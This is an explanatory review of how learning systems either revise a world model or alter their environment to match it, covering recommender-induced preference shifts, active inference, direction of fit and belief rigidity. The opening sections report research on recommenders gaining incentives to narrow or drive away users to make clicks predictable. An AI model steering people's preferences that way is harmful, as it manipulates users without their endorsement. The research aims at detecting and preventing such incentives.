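# Agents that reshape their environment to fit a fixed world model rather than revising it

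## Two ways to remove a mismatch between a model and the world

When a learning system makes wrong predictions, it can change its model of the world, or it can change the world until the predictions hold. Content recommenders, the programs that choose which articles or videos each person sees, can do both. Suppose a company scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts what people will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

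It can be hard to tell from accuracy alone which has happened. Suppose half the users have regular habits, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half have varied tastes, and it predicts theirs correctly 60% of the time, so overall accuracy is 75%. If the recommender learns more about the varied users and reaches 80% with them, overall accuracy rises to 85%. Overall accuracy also rises to 85% if the recommender learns nothing, but months of seeing the same few kinds of article narrow those users' tastes until the old predictions are right 80% of the time. If many of the varied users instead get bored and leave, until they make up only a fifth of the audience, overall accuracy rises to 84%, even though the recommender predicts no individual any better than before.

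The narrowing and the departures are both examples of auto-induced distribution shift, a change in a system's own input data that its behaviour has caused. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of case turns up in the data. A crash predictor that learned from summer driving and then meets snowy roads also faces a distribution shift, but not an auto-induced one, because the predictor didn't cause the snow. Krueger and colleagues also separate a change in who the users are from a change in what a given user wants. As an example of the first, a media outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. As an example of the second, exposure to a false story makes people more likely to think it accurate, and so presumably more interested in others like it.

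### Loss, reward and the assumption of a fixed world

A world model is a system's internal account of how its observations arise, which it uses to predict what comes next. The term has no settled technical definition. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory reports in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that researchers across AI build what they call world models without agreeing on what these should predict or how to build them. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey concerned mainly with robots, defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the task-relevant parts of the environment may change, given a history of interaction and perhaps a planned series of actions. By that definition, even a system that predicts clicks has a narrow world model, one that covers only its users.

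Prediction error is the gap between what the model predicted and what the system then observed. The loss is a single number calculated from that error. If a recommender gives a click a probability of 0.7 and the user clicks, the error is 0.3, and the squared error, one common loss, is 0.09. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average loss over many examples.

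Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training systems that make a series of decisions. In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, an agent acts on an environment and receives observations back. Its policy is the rule that picks each action. A reward function $R$ gives a number for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

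$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

The later states in that sum depend on the earlier actions, so an agent can collect more reward by steering its environment into states where reward is easy to get. People usually build agents to do this.

Prediction from recorded examples instead assumes that every example comes independently from the same unchanging source. If that were true, a recommender could not improve its score by altering its users, because nothing it did would affect the next example. The assumption is convenient but often false. *Hidden Incentives* gives the example of online learning, where a system keeps training on new data while in use. Even research on changing data has tended to set the problem aside. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, covers only cases where the data do not depend on the model,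 and lists recommenders, dialogue agents and fraud detection among the settings it leaves out.

### Three responses to a failed prediction

A delivery robot's model predicts an open doorway at the end of a corridor, but its camera shows a closed door. The robot could re-estimate the present state, since it might have miscounted and be in the next corridor along. It could revise the model to predict that this door will be shut in the evening. Or it could act on the world and push the door open.

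The mathematics keeps these apart. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses the usual formal setting, in which the true state $s$ of the environment is hidden and the agent receives only partial observations $o$. The agent keeps a belief $b_t(s)$, a probability for each state it might be in. Its model has two parts: $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s')$, the chance of observing $o$ in state $s'$. After an action and an observation, the belief becomes

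$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s')\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum gives where the agent should now be, according to its model, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit what the agent has just seen. Re-estimating changes only $b$, while relearning changes $P$ and $O$. Acting changes $s$ through the environment's real dynamics, which may differ from $P$, so an agent with a bad model can choose an action for one effect and get another.

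Relearning is also slower than re-estimating. In Murphy's account, the agent updates its internal state after every observation, and it uses stored observations, actions and rewards to improve its policy and, in some designs, its world model. Relearning may not happen at all once a system is in use.

A model is "fixed" here if relearning is absent, blocked or too slow. Relearning is absent when a company trains a system once and releases it with its parameters frozen. It is blocked when the design gives the model so much weight against new observations that they cannot change it. It may be too slow when engineers retrain a recommender every month but the recommender changes its users' habits within a week. All these systems can keep updating their estimates of the current state, but better estimates will not remove errors that come from the model itself. Those errors persist until someone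 corrects the model or the world changes.

The Shanghai team gives a reason to expect such errors from a static model of a physical system. The system keeps changing, and the rare failures that matter most may never appear in the training data. These errors don't by themselves make an agent reshape its environment, since it can keep acting on a model that is wrong.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers have long drawn a related distinction between correcting a description and correcting an action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. In John Searle's version, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the man's wife has given him a list that reads beans, butter, bacon and bread, and the detective's list is identical when the man leaves the store. Suppose the man actually bought pork chops instead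 of bacon. The detective can correct his list by erasing "bacon" and writing "pork chops", but the shopper cannot fix his mistake by changing his own list. As Anscombe put it, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance".

Searle called this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list should match the world, as a statement should, while the shopper's list is meant to get the world to match it, like an order or a promise. Likewise, beliefs should match the world, while desires lead people to try to make the world match them.

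For machines, the most useful way to distinguish beliefs from desires is by what each state does. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief tends to disappear when its holder has a contrary perception, whereas a desire tends to endure and to dispose its holder to bring about the thing desired. By that test, a world model functions as a goal if observations never change it and its errors trigger actions that bring the world into line with it, even if an engineer built it as a description.

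Resistance to evidence is not enough to distinguish a desire from a belief. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that some beliefs are stubborn. Their example is Nicole, who remains sure that God exists while granting that the existence of evil makes it look otherwise. Her conviction is still a belief rather than a wish. Desires can also be fickle, as when a football fan stops rooting for a team that starts losing. These cases are a problem for Smith's theory of the mind. The same point applies to machines, where a model that stays fixed despite contrary evidence counts as a goal only if its errors also drive action.

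Predictions about the future are harder to classify as beliefs or goals than descriptions of the present. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, compares a mistaken belief about a future event with an unsatisfied desire, since in both cases the world did not turn out as the mind represented it. The content alone is not enough to distinguish them, so "this user will click on the football story" could be a forecast or a target. To tell which it is, one has to look at what happens in the system when the user does not click.

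Theories of the brain face the same difficulty. According to predictive processing, everything the mind does serves to reduce prediction error. Active inference, a leading account of action in that tradition, explains both perception and action as ways of minimizing a single quantity called free energy. Shea (2013), in *Perception vs Action*, grants that the computations may be the same but argues that the direction of fit differs. In perception, the agent revises its expectation to fit the input, while in action it keeps the expectation fixed and changes the input. In Shea's example, when blood sugar drops below its target level, the body cannot revise its expectation, so it must act to raise the level.

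According to Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, active inference has yet to explain what determines, in general, whether an error leads to revision or to action. Vance argues that targets the system cannot revise may explain how the body regulates blood sugar, but that most goals are flexible and need constant revision as they are pursued. For an engineered system, it is often easier to tell which will happen, because someone chose which numbers training would adjust and which it would leave alone.

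### Three questions to ask of any system

Whether a system will reshape its surroundings, and has any reason to, depends on whether it can influence its own data, whether its training credits it for doing so, and whether its model can be corrected.

Predictive systems differ greatly in how much they influence what they predict. A program that forecasts tomorrow's rain has no effect on the rain, but a recommender affects the people whose clicks it predicts every time it shows them something. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a company that chooses a recommender is also choosing, knowingly or not, what states to induce in its users.

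A recommender can change its users' tastes without being rewarded in training for doing so. If training counts only the immediate result of each recommendation, users may still drift towards narrower tastes, but the drift is a side effect because the later benefit of having predictable users isn't counted. Training the same recommender on clicks over several months does count that benefit. Carroll and colleagues argue that optimisation over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The stated objective is not always a reliable guide to whether a system has this incentive. In simple experiments, Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer layer of training could introduce it while the measure of performance stayed the same.

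Frequent retraining corrects some of a model's errors, but it does not necessarily prevent the system from changing its environment. A recommender that engineers retrain every night can still reshape its audience, because each round of training fits the model to people whom earlier versions have already influenced. A rain forecaster with a frozen model, by contrast, may be badly wrong for years without changing anything. A fixed model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to alter its world, and a change in the world does not show that training rewarded that change.

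### When changing the world is right

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a fixed target and switches on the heating when the room gets too cold. It influences its own data and never revises its target. Its owner wants both behaviors, because a thermostat that lowered its target to match a cold house would leave the house cold.

Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works well, drivers brake and avoid the collision, which makes the alarm's prediction false and leaves fewer crashes in its data. This is a welcome case of auto-induced distribution shift. In their medical example, a model gave asthmatic patients a lower predicted risk from pneumonia, but their risk was lower because they had been getting more aggressive care. Doctors who eased off treatment because of the prediction would also make it false, and would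 harm their patients.

The problem is change that nobody intended, or that the people affected would not endorse. The line between acceptable and problematic change is easy to draw for a thermostat but harder for people's preferences, which also change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the way users would have changed without the recommender's interference could count as safe. Krueger and colleagues also do not want a system that works to keep people as they are, and they distinguish giving a system no incentive to change preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. In principle, a designer could suitably reward or penalize every way a system might raise its score. Krueger and colleagues consider that intractable in real settings, so they focus on managing the incentives that training creates.

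## Active inference: one quantity reduced by both belief and action

The delivery robot at the closed door could re-estimate where it was, relearn its model, or push the door open. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many collaborators, treats all three as ways to reduce free energy. The theory began as an account of how living things stay alive. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) explain in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* that an organism can survive in only some of the states it could occupy. A human body works best at about 37°C, and a reading of 29°C or 41°C is rare and a sign of danger. An animal therefore tends to survive if its observations stay close to those typical of its kind or, in the theory's terms, if its surprise stays low.

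### Free energy and its two terms

The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of $o$ under the agent's model. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, warn against confusing this quantity with the feeling of surprise.

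An agent usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to add up the probability of the observation over every hidden state that might have produced it. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate. Let $q(s)$ be the agent's current belief about the hidden state $s$, and let $p(o,s)$ be the probability that its model gives to that state and the observation occurring together. Free energy is the average, over the agent's belief, of the difference between their logarithms:

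$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\right]$$

The joint probability $p(o,s)$ equals $p(s \mid o)\,p(o)$. Here $p(s \mid o)$ is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give the agent after the observation. Substituting this into the definition splits free energy into two terms:

$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\right]}_{\text{divergence}} \;\underbrace{-\,\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprise}}$$

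The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

Perception and action share an objective, but perception changes only $q$. Since the surprise term does not contain $q$, perception can shrink only the divergence, and it can shrink that no further once the belief matches the exact posterior. An agent that perceives perfectly can therefore still be in a state that is very improbable under its model. Action can lower the surprise itself because it changes $o$. Bruineberg and colleagues accordingly hold that an agent can reduce surprise only by acting, either on the world, as when it moves into the shade, or on its own body, as when it sweats. This is true as long as the model stays fixed, since relearning would change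 $p$ and therefore which observations are surprising.

McGregor and colleagues also give a second way to divide free energy, which shows what action does when the belief stays put:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(o \mid s)\right]$$

The first term compares the belief with the prior $p(s)$, the probabilities the model gave each state before the observation. Only the second term contains the observation, and it is lowest when the agent observes what its belief predicts. The best action by this rule is the one that makes the observation match that prediction, even if the belief was initially wrong.

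### A room at 18 degrees

Suppose a room is at 18 degrees. An agent's prior for the temperature is normal with a mean of 22, and in its model the thermometer's error has a variance of 1. The agent can heat the room by $a$ degrees, with an effort penalty of $a^2/2$. Every thermometer reading happens to be exact, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

How the agent responds depends on precision, which is the inverse of variance and sets how much weight a belief or an observation carries. A prior with a variance of 0.1 has a precision of 10, and one with a variance of 10 has a precision of 0.1. According to the model, readings should scatter around 22 with a variance $S$, the sum of the prior variance and the observation variance. Apart from a constant, the surprise of a reading is its squared distance from 22 divided by $2S$. After heating, the reading is $18 + a$, so the agent minimises

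$$\frac{(4-a)^2}{2S} + \frac{a^2}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = (4-a)/S$, and therefore

$$a = \frac{4}{1+S}$$

The agent then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which moves the mean from 22 towards the new reading. The fraction of the distance it moves is the prior variance divided by $S$.

| Prior variance | Heating | Room afterwards | Belief afterwards | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
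| 10 | 0.33 | 18.33 | 18.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 19.33 | 20.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 19.90 | 21.81 | 0.19 |

The two agents have the same objective, heater and evidence, but the one with the vague prior mostly changes its belief, while the one with the precise prior mostly changes the room.

Precision has this effect on heating only because the agents are penalized for effort. Without the penalty, all three agents would heat the room to 22 degrees. With it, even an agent with a perfectly rigid prior would heat by only 2 degrees and attribute the rest of the gap to thermometer error. The agent with a prior variance of 0.1 comes close to this, and ends up believing that the room is at 21.8 degrees when it is at 19.9.

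In the middle row, the agent starts with a free energy of 9.42, the sum of a surprise of 5.27 and a divergence of 4.15. If it updates its belief and leaves the heater off, the divergence disappears, but free energy cannot fall below 5.27. Heating by 1.33 degrees reduces the surprise to 3.04 but adds an effort penalty of 0.89. Relearning, by moving the mean of the prior to 18, would have reduced the surprise to 1.27 without any heating, but the example rules this out by holding the prior fixed from one day to the next.

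### Why movement requires discounting the senses

Active inference explains bodily movement in much the same way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the sensations match. At first, signals from the muscles and joints accurately show that the arm is still hanging down. If the brain gave those signals their full weight, it would revise its prediction and the arm would stay where it was. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, argue that the brain must lower the precision of this evidence while the body moves. They use this to explain sensory attenuation, the well-documented finding that people feel the effects of their own movements less strongly than identical sensations with an outside cause, which is why people can hardly tickle themselves. *Reframing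 the lived experience of persistent dizziness* (2026) describes a similar case, in which vision is briefly suppressed during each eye movement so that people don't see the world sweep past.

Brown and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated subject that could press with a finger. The subject sensed its own effort, which only its own pressing could produce, and touch, which an outside force could also produce. They gave it a brief prior expectation of pressing and set the level of attenuation, which is how sharply the precision of its senses fell as the force it expected to produce rose. With strong attenuation, the subject pressed normally. When they cut the attenuation parameter from 6 to 2, the evidence of stillness outweighed the expectation and the subject largely failed to move. Across a wider range of settings, the force grew as the prior became more precise relative to the senses,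 reaching about half its maximum when the two were equally precise.

In the heating example, a less precise thermometer leads to *less* heating, because the agent gives the error less weight relative to the penalty on effort. Brown and colleagues' equation for action has no such penalty. In their simulation, movement depends on a short-lived expectation lasting long enough to trigger it, and weaker evidence against the expectation helps it last.

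The human evidence comes partly from force-matching experiments, in which people feel a force and then try to reproduce it. They press too hard when they press directly on themselves, and are more accurate when they use a robot to apply the force. The simulated subject made the same mistake, by amounts very close to those in the published data. The match depends on the assumption that people report the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the force's intensity. Attenuation widens that interval, so a person's own push seems weaker than it is. Better evidence for the account is that people also become less sensitive to outside touches while they move. Earlier theories, in which the brain subtracts the sensations it expects from its own movement, have trouble explaining this, because the brain could not have predicted a touch the experimenter chose.

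A brain could also get the body moving by making its predictions more precise. Brown and colleagues simulated this by weakening the attenuation and raising the precision of the prior expectations by a factor of about 55. The simulated subject moved and perceived the forces accurately, but it also inferred that something outside was pushing back against its finger, when nothing was. The prediction and the contrary evidence were both so precise that only an imaginary opposing force could reconcile them. Brown and colleagues compare this to the delusions of outside control that some people with schizophrenia have, and people with schizophrenia do make smaller errors in force-matching experiments. The comparison with illness is speculative, but the simulation shows that an agent that holds a prediction too firmly can move correctly and still infer a false cause for what it senses.

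### One target for beliefs and actions

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, put perception and action into one formula that also covers many methods from machine learning. Let $x$ stand for everything the agent senses and $z$ for its internal variables, such as its beliefs about hidden states. The actual distribution $p_\phi(x,z)$ describes how often each combination occurs, given the parameters $\phi$ that the agent can adjust. The target distribution $\tau(x,z)$ describes how often each combination should occur. The agent minimises the divergence between them:

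$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\right]$$

Perception lowers this number by changing how $z$ depends on what the agent has sensed, and action lowers it by changing what the agent senses next. The agent uses the same $\tau$ both as the model from which it infers its beliefs and as the preference that guides its actions. If the agent can't influence its data, as when it learns from a fixed set of recordings, the formula reduces to free energy. If $\tau$ gives each sequence of observations a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the result is a form of reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied experience.

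That bonus makes the formula different from minimising surprise alone. Suppose the target assigns a probability of 0.7 to a warm room and 0.3 to a cool one. An agent that minimises average surprise will spend all its time in the warm room, because every visit to the cool one is more surprising. An agent that minimises the divergence will split its time 70 to 30, which brings the divergence to zero, whereas staying in the warm room would leave it at 0.36. Hafner and colleagues say that active inference agents minimise average surprise, and so settle into narrower niches in environments where some places are noisier than others. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, treats the same contrast, between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives, as the key to why some agents explore and others don't.

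In this framework an agent can revise its model, but only within a fixed class of models. Hafner and colleagues expect the agent to end up in a niche where it meets each kind of input in proportion to how well that class can predict it, and to avoid inputs the class cannot predict at all. They conclude that designers should give agents more expressive models so that the agents can inhabit larger niches. It also follows that an agent with a crude model could narrow its surroundings even though its learning works as designed. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it reports no experiments.

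### When the environment adapts as well

Bruineberg and colleagues studied environments that change as a by-product of what the agent does, as well as when the agent sets out to change them. Biologists call an organism's alteration of its own surroundings niche construction. One example is the desire path, a track that appears across a park because people keep cutting the corner. Each person who takes the shortcut makes it easier to walk, which attracts others.

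Their simulated agent starts in the bottom left corner of an 8-by-8 maze and has to reach the top left, preferably without stepping on closed squares. It can sense only where it is and whether its current square is open or closed. It counts the open and closed observations for each square and uses the ratio of the two counts to estimate the chance that the square is open. The starting counts determine how fast it learns. If an agent starts with counts of ⅛ and ⅛, a single closed observation makes it 90% sure the square is closed. If it starts with 2 and 2, the same observation makes it only 60% sure.

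The maze has counts of its own. Each visit to a square adds one to its open count, so the squares the agent visits most become the most likely to be open. The maze changes quickly if its starting counts are low and hardly at all if they are high. The agent's model does not include this effect, so the agent does not count opening a square as a benefit when it plans.

Fast and slow learners made four attempts, of 16 moves each, at changeable and rigid mazes. In the rigid maze, only the fast learner found the existing open route. In the changeable maze, the fast learner took the same route. Its first attempts had begun to open a shorter one, but it had already marked those squares as closed and never went back to check. The slow learner kept heading straight for its destination, which gradually opened a path through squares that had been closed.

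This is a clear case of a world changing to suit a model that changes too slowly, without any incentive to bring the change about. Over 32 attempts, however, the fast learner in the rigid maze had the lowest free energy, because it soon knew its surroundings and could rely on them, so reshaping the maze was not the best way to reduce free energy. The fast learner in the changeable maze was always mildly surprised because it kept altering the maze it was trying to predict. The slow learner gradually improved in the changeable maze but remained mildly surprised in the rigid one.

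Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that free energy reaches its minimum at a stable arrangement of the agent and environment together. At one extreme, an adaptable agent in a rigid environment learns, and at the other, a rigid agent in a compliant environment makes the world conform to its expectations. They describe the maze as "learning" about the agent, and *Extended active inference* (2020) extends the symmetry by assigning the niche its own free energy. In the simulation, the maze only counts visits, and a visit can only make a square more open. The agent's persistence might not have worked in an environment that wears out with use, such as a road with too much traffic.

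### A goal under the name of a belief

The agent in the heating example expects 22 degrees however often the thermometer reads 18, and it turns on the heater to close the gap. This expectation functions as a desire by Michael Smith's test, which leads to the main objection to explaining action by fixed priors. If a designer can turn any goal into a "belief" by preventing evidence from changing it, then the claim that agents act to confirm their beliefs explains very little, because it would be true of anything that pursues a goal.

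Friston and his collaborators accept part of this. In Bruineberg and colleagues' example, a person under a scalding shower correctly infers that the water is too hot. Being in water that hot is itself surprising for a person, so they reach for the tap. Bruineberg and colleagues compare an agent without preferences to a rigorous scientist, who probes the world to find out how it works. An agent with preferences is more like a "crooked scientist", who expects a particular result and changes the world to get it.

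McGregor and colleagues think the usual wording hides the difference between a prediction and an intention. They propose "expectance" as a general term for both, and point out that active inference doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which of the two an expectance is. They also note that an engineer can easily keep beliefs and intentions separate, because a program can evaluate the same free energy formula once with the agent's belief and once with its goal.

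A practical reason to represent beliefs and preferences separately is that an agent using one distribution for both tends to believe it already has what it strongly wants. In the heating example, the agent with the strongest preference misjudged the temperature by almost two degrees, and Brown and colleagues' simulated subject perceived a force that did not exist.

Newer versions of active inference, which usually describe the world as a set of discrete states, avoid this by using separate distributions for beliefs and desires. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) identify beliefs with the agent's posterior over hidden states and over the parameters of its model, and desires with its prior preferences. A prior preference is a probability distribution over observations that encodes what the agent seeks, and the agent does not use it to infer what is true. The agent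 can therefore believe that it is in one state while wanting an observation that this state does not produce. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether the distinction is needed, and that some argue a single class of expectations is enough.

Planning needs a further formula, because an action can affect only observations that have not yet happened. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, score each possible series of actions $\pi$ by its expected free energy. In their experiments the agent observes the state directly, so they define preferences over states:

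$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^{*}(s)\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[H[P(o \mid s)]\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \text{expected information gain}$$

The agent applies the formula to each future step and adds up the results. $Q(s \mid \pi)$ is where the agent's model predicts the actions will lead, and $P^{*}(s)$ is the fixed preference distribution. Risk is the distance between the two. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be in the states the agent expects to reach. The last term favours actions that would teach the agent more about how its environment works. The agent learns the model behind $Q$ from experience, while the designer usually specifies $P^{*}$ in advance. Bruineberg and colleagues also use prior preferences to explain why such an agent would not stay in a dark room, where its observations would be easy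 to predict.

The heating example gives a different result with two distributions. Suppose the agent knows that the room is at 18 degrees and that heating by $a$ will bring it to $18 + a$. Its preference is a normal distribution with mean 22 and variance $v$. Minimising risk plus the same effort cost now gives $a = 4/(1+v)$. With a variance of 0.1, the agent heats by 3.64 degrees, compared with 1.90 before, and correctly believes that the room is at 21.64. It can no longer attribute the gap to thermometer error, so it heats more and has more accurate beliefs.

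This version avoids the problem of wishful belief by treating the distribution that drives the agent to act as a goal, which concedes the objection. The goal is expressed as a probability distribution so that the agent can weigh it against uncertainty in the same units. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers who test active inference in standard reinforcement learning tasks commonly treat the reward signal as the agent's preferred observation. Such an agent changes the world to fit its preferences, while its world model remains open to correction. Only the older, single-prior version describes an agent that literally changes the world to fit its model.

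A designer still has to choose the preferences, and Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. Their agents had to cross a 3-by-3 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, without knowing at first how their actions would move them. Some agents had "hard" preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" preferences, which gave some probability to squares near the goal. Half of each group had a separate preference for every time step, which laid out a route, and the rest had only the final goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 attempts.

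With hard preferences and a route, every agent reached the goal on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and a route learned more slowly and occasionally failed even late in training. Agents without a route succeeded much less reliably. Their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt, then recovered to at least 60% on most later attempts. Soft preferences worked slightly better than hard ones for these agents. But the agents without a route eventually discovered all six shortest paths and learned more about how the grid worked. Torresan and colleagues suggest that they might cope better if something blocked one of the paths. The agents with a route ended up with poorer world models because they had little reason to go anywhere else and so collected less evidence, not because they rejected any. Because the grid was so small, it is unclear how large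 the effect would be in a realistic environment.

### Action without a prior error

Vance argues that an agent with separate preferences doesn't need a prediction error to start each movement, although active inference holds that the human body does. On Brown and colleagues' account, the balance of precision determines whether an error leads to movement or to a revised prediction, but a single movement needs both. As a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends the muscles a series of signals and corrects them using feedback from the arm. According to active inference, the same nerve pathways carry the prediction of where the arm should go and the estimate of where it is. The brain would have to switch rapidly between the two, and Vance doubts that it could keep track of the intended path while estimating the actual one.

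Vance also draws on studies of people who have lost all sense of the position and movement of their limbs. One man could perform many familiar hand movements quickly and accurately without useful feedback from his hands. Another, with his eyes closed, reached for a target as accurately as other people when he moved fast, but made much larger errors at slow and natural speeds. In active inference, the signal to the muscles is the difference between the predicted sensation and the feedback. Without feedback, the whole prediction goes to the muscles, so at any speed it should produce a very different movement than it would with feedback.

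A defender could answer that these patients' brains have learned to send different predictions. Vance replies that the first man could still drive his old car, even at night, but found it impossible to learn to drive a new one. That would be odd if his brain had relearned how to control his body, which is a much larger task. Each of these findings comes from a single patient, so they are better evidence against one theory of the nerves and muscles than against the whole idea of reducing errors through action.

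Vance's alternative borrows from optimal feedback control, a leading theory of movement outside this tradition. A controller in the brain sends commands straight to the muscles and a copy of each command to a separate system that predicts the resulting sensations. Feedback can then correct the movement while it is under way. Fast movements leave little time for feedback, which would explain why losing feedback matters less for them. Vance still thinks the mind works to minimise prediction error overall. On this view, though, the action prevents an error that would have occurred if the body had stayed still, and no error has to occur before the action.

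McGregor and colleagues reach a similar position from the engineering side. They object that the brain has to learn how muscle signals relate to sensations, so a theory cannot assume that a sensory error translates directly into a muscle command. It is also hard to say what the equivalent error would be for a bacterium or a swarm of bees. Their simulated agent instead uses its model to predict how each action would affect everything it senses, and chooses accordingly. Such an agent can start changing its environment even when all its predictions are correct.

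## What keeps a wrong model from being revised

The heating agent kept expecting 22 degrees because it could not relearn in that example. Systems that learn can also keep a wrong model. Their training may have ended, they may give their existing beliefs too much weight, or they may be penalized for changing them. The truth may not be among the hypotheses they can represent, or their own choices may keep them from seeing contrary evidence.

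None of these causes changes the world by itself. A diner who has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back will keep a low opinion of it, even if the food is usually excellent, but the restaurant stays the same. A critic who has the same bad meal might write a review that drives customers away, until the good cook leaves and the food becomes as bad as the review described. The critic has then changed the restaurant and removed the evidence that the diner only avoided. Most research on persistent wrong models is about avoiding evidence.

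### Weights frozen after training

Retraining can correct a language model's frozen weights, though it has its own problems if the model has influenced the new training text. Before retraining, the model can still respond to new information in its context, the text it is working on.

Language models often revise their conclusions badly. *DERELAB* (2026) tests them on reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. It found statistically significant confirmation bias, a tendency to hold on to an existing belief against the evidence, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. When a new fact weakened a conclusion, GPT-5-mini recognised this 95% of the time but gave the right revised answer only 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85% and 15%, so noticing the conflict was evidently not the main difficulty for either model. Qwen3-32B showed almost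 no bias when it reasoned at length before answering, so frozen weights do not make this failure inevitable.

### Confidence and the cost of changing a belief

An over-precise prior weakens the effect of each observation, and it can also stop an agent from collecting observations at all. Suppose a commuter thinks that one route takes 20 minutes and another takes 30. If the commuter is unsure of both estimates, the second route is worth trying once, because it might be faster and save time every day afterwards. If the commuter is nearly certain of both, a trial seems pointless. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning. Once an agent is confident in its estimates, rightly or wrongly, it puts almost no value on further information and always takes the action it rates highest.

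People may also resist changing their minds because it takes effort or because it would cost them friends or status. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model this by assuming that a person with prior $p(s)$ who observes $o$ adopts the belief $q(s)$ that maximises

$$U[q,o] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(o \mid s)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\right]$$

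Here $U$ is how pleasant or useful the belief is to hold, $\alpha$ is how much the person cares about explaining the evidence, and $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the prior. If $U$ is constant and $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, the result is Bayes' rule. If believing in state $s$ has an appeal $u(s)$, and $U$ is the average of that appeal over the belief, the solution is

$$q(s) \;\propto\; p(s)\; p(o \mid s)^{\alpha/\lambda}\; e^{u(s)/\lambda}$$

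Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a project is in trouble, then gets news that is nine times as likely if the project is in trouble than if it isn't. With $\alpha = 1$ and no preference either way, Bayes' rule raises the 30% to 79%. With $\lambda = 4$, it rises only to 43%. Three more equally strong pieces of news would bring the belief to 79%, so the revision is delayed but not permanently prevented.

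A preference can do more lasting damage. If the manager applies the formula to each new piece of news, the appeal of the comfortable belief counts every time. A manager who wants the project to be fine can then become *more* confident that it is, even as mildly bad news keeps arriving.

Hyland and Albarracin simulated only single updates. When $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ was low, two simulated people with the same prior and evidence but opposite preferences ended up with very different beliefs. When a simulated person had to choose between welcome evidence that required a large change of belief and unwelcome evidence that required a small one, a high enough $\lambda$, the penalty on changing beliefs, led them to choose the unwelcome evidence. The model reproduces familiar human biases in outline, but Hyland and Albarracin have not yet tested its predictions on people.

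### Hypotheses that exclude the truth

More data will not correct a misspecified model, which is one whose hypotheses do not include the truth. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the example of an instructor who praises students after some performances and criticises them after others. Each performance is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's comments have no effect. Performance will still usually improve after a bad result and decline after a good one, because extreme results are rare.

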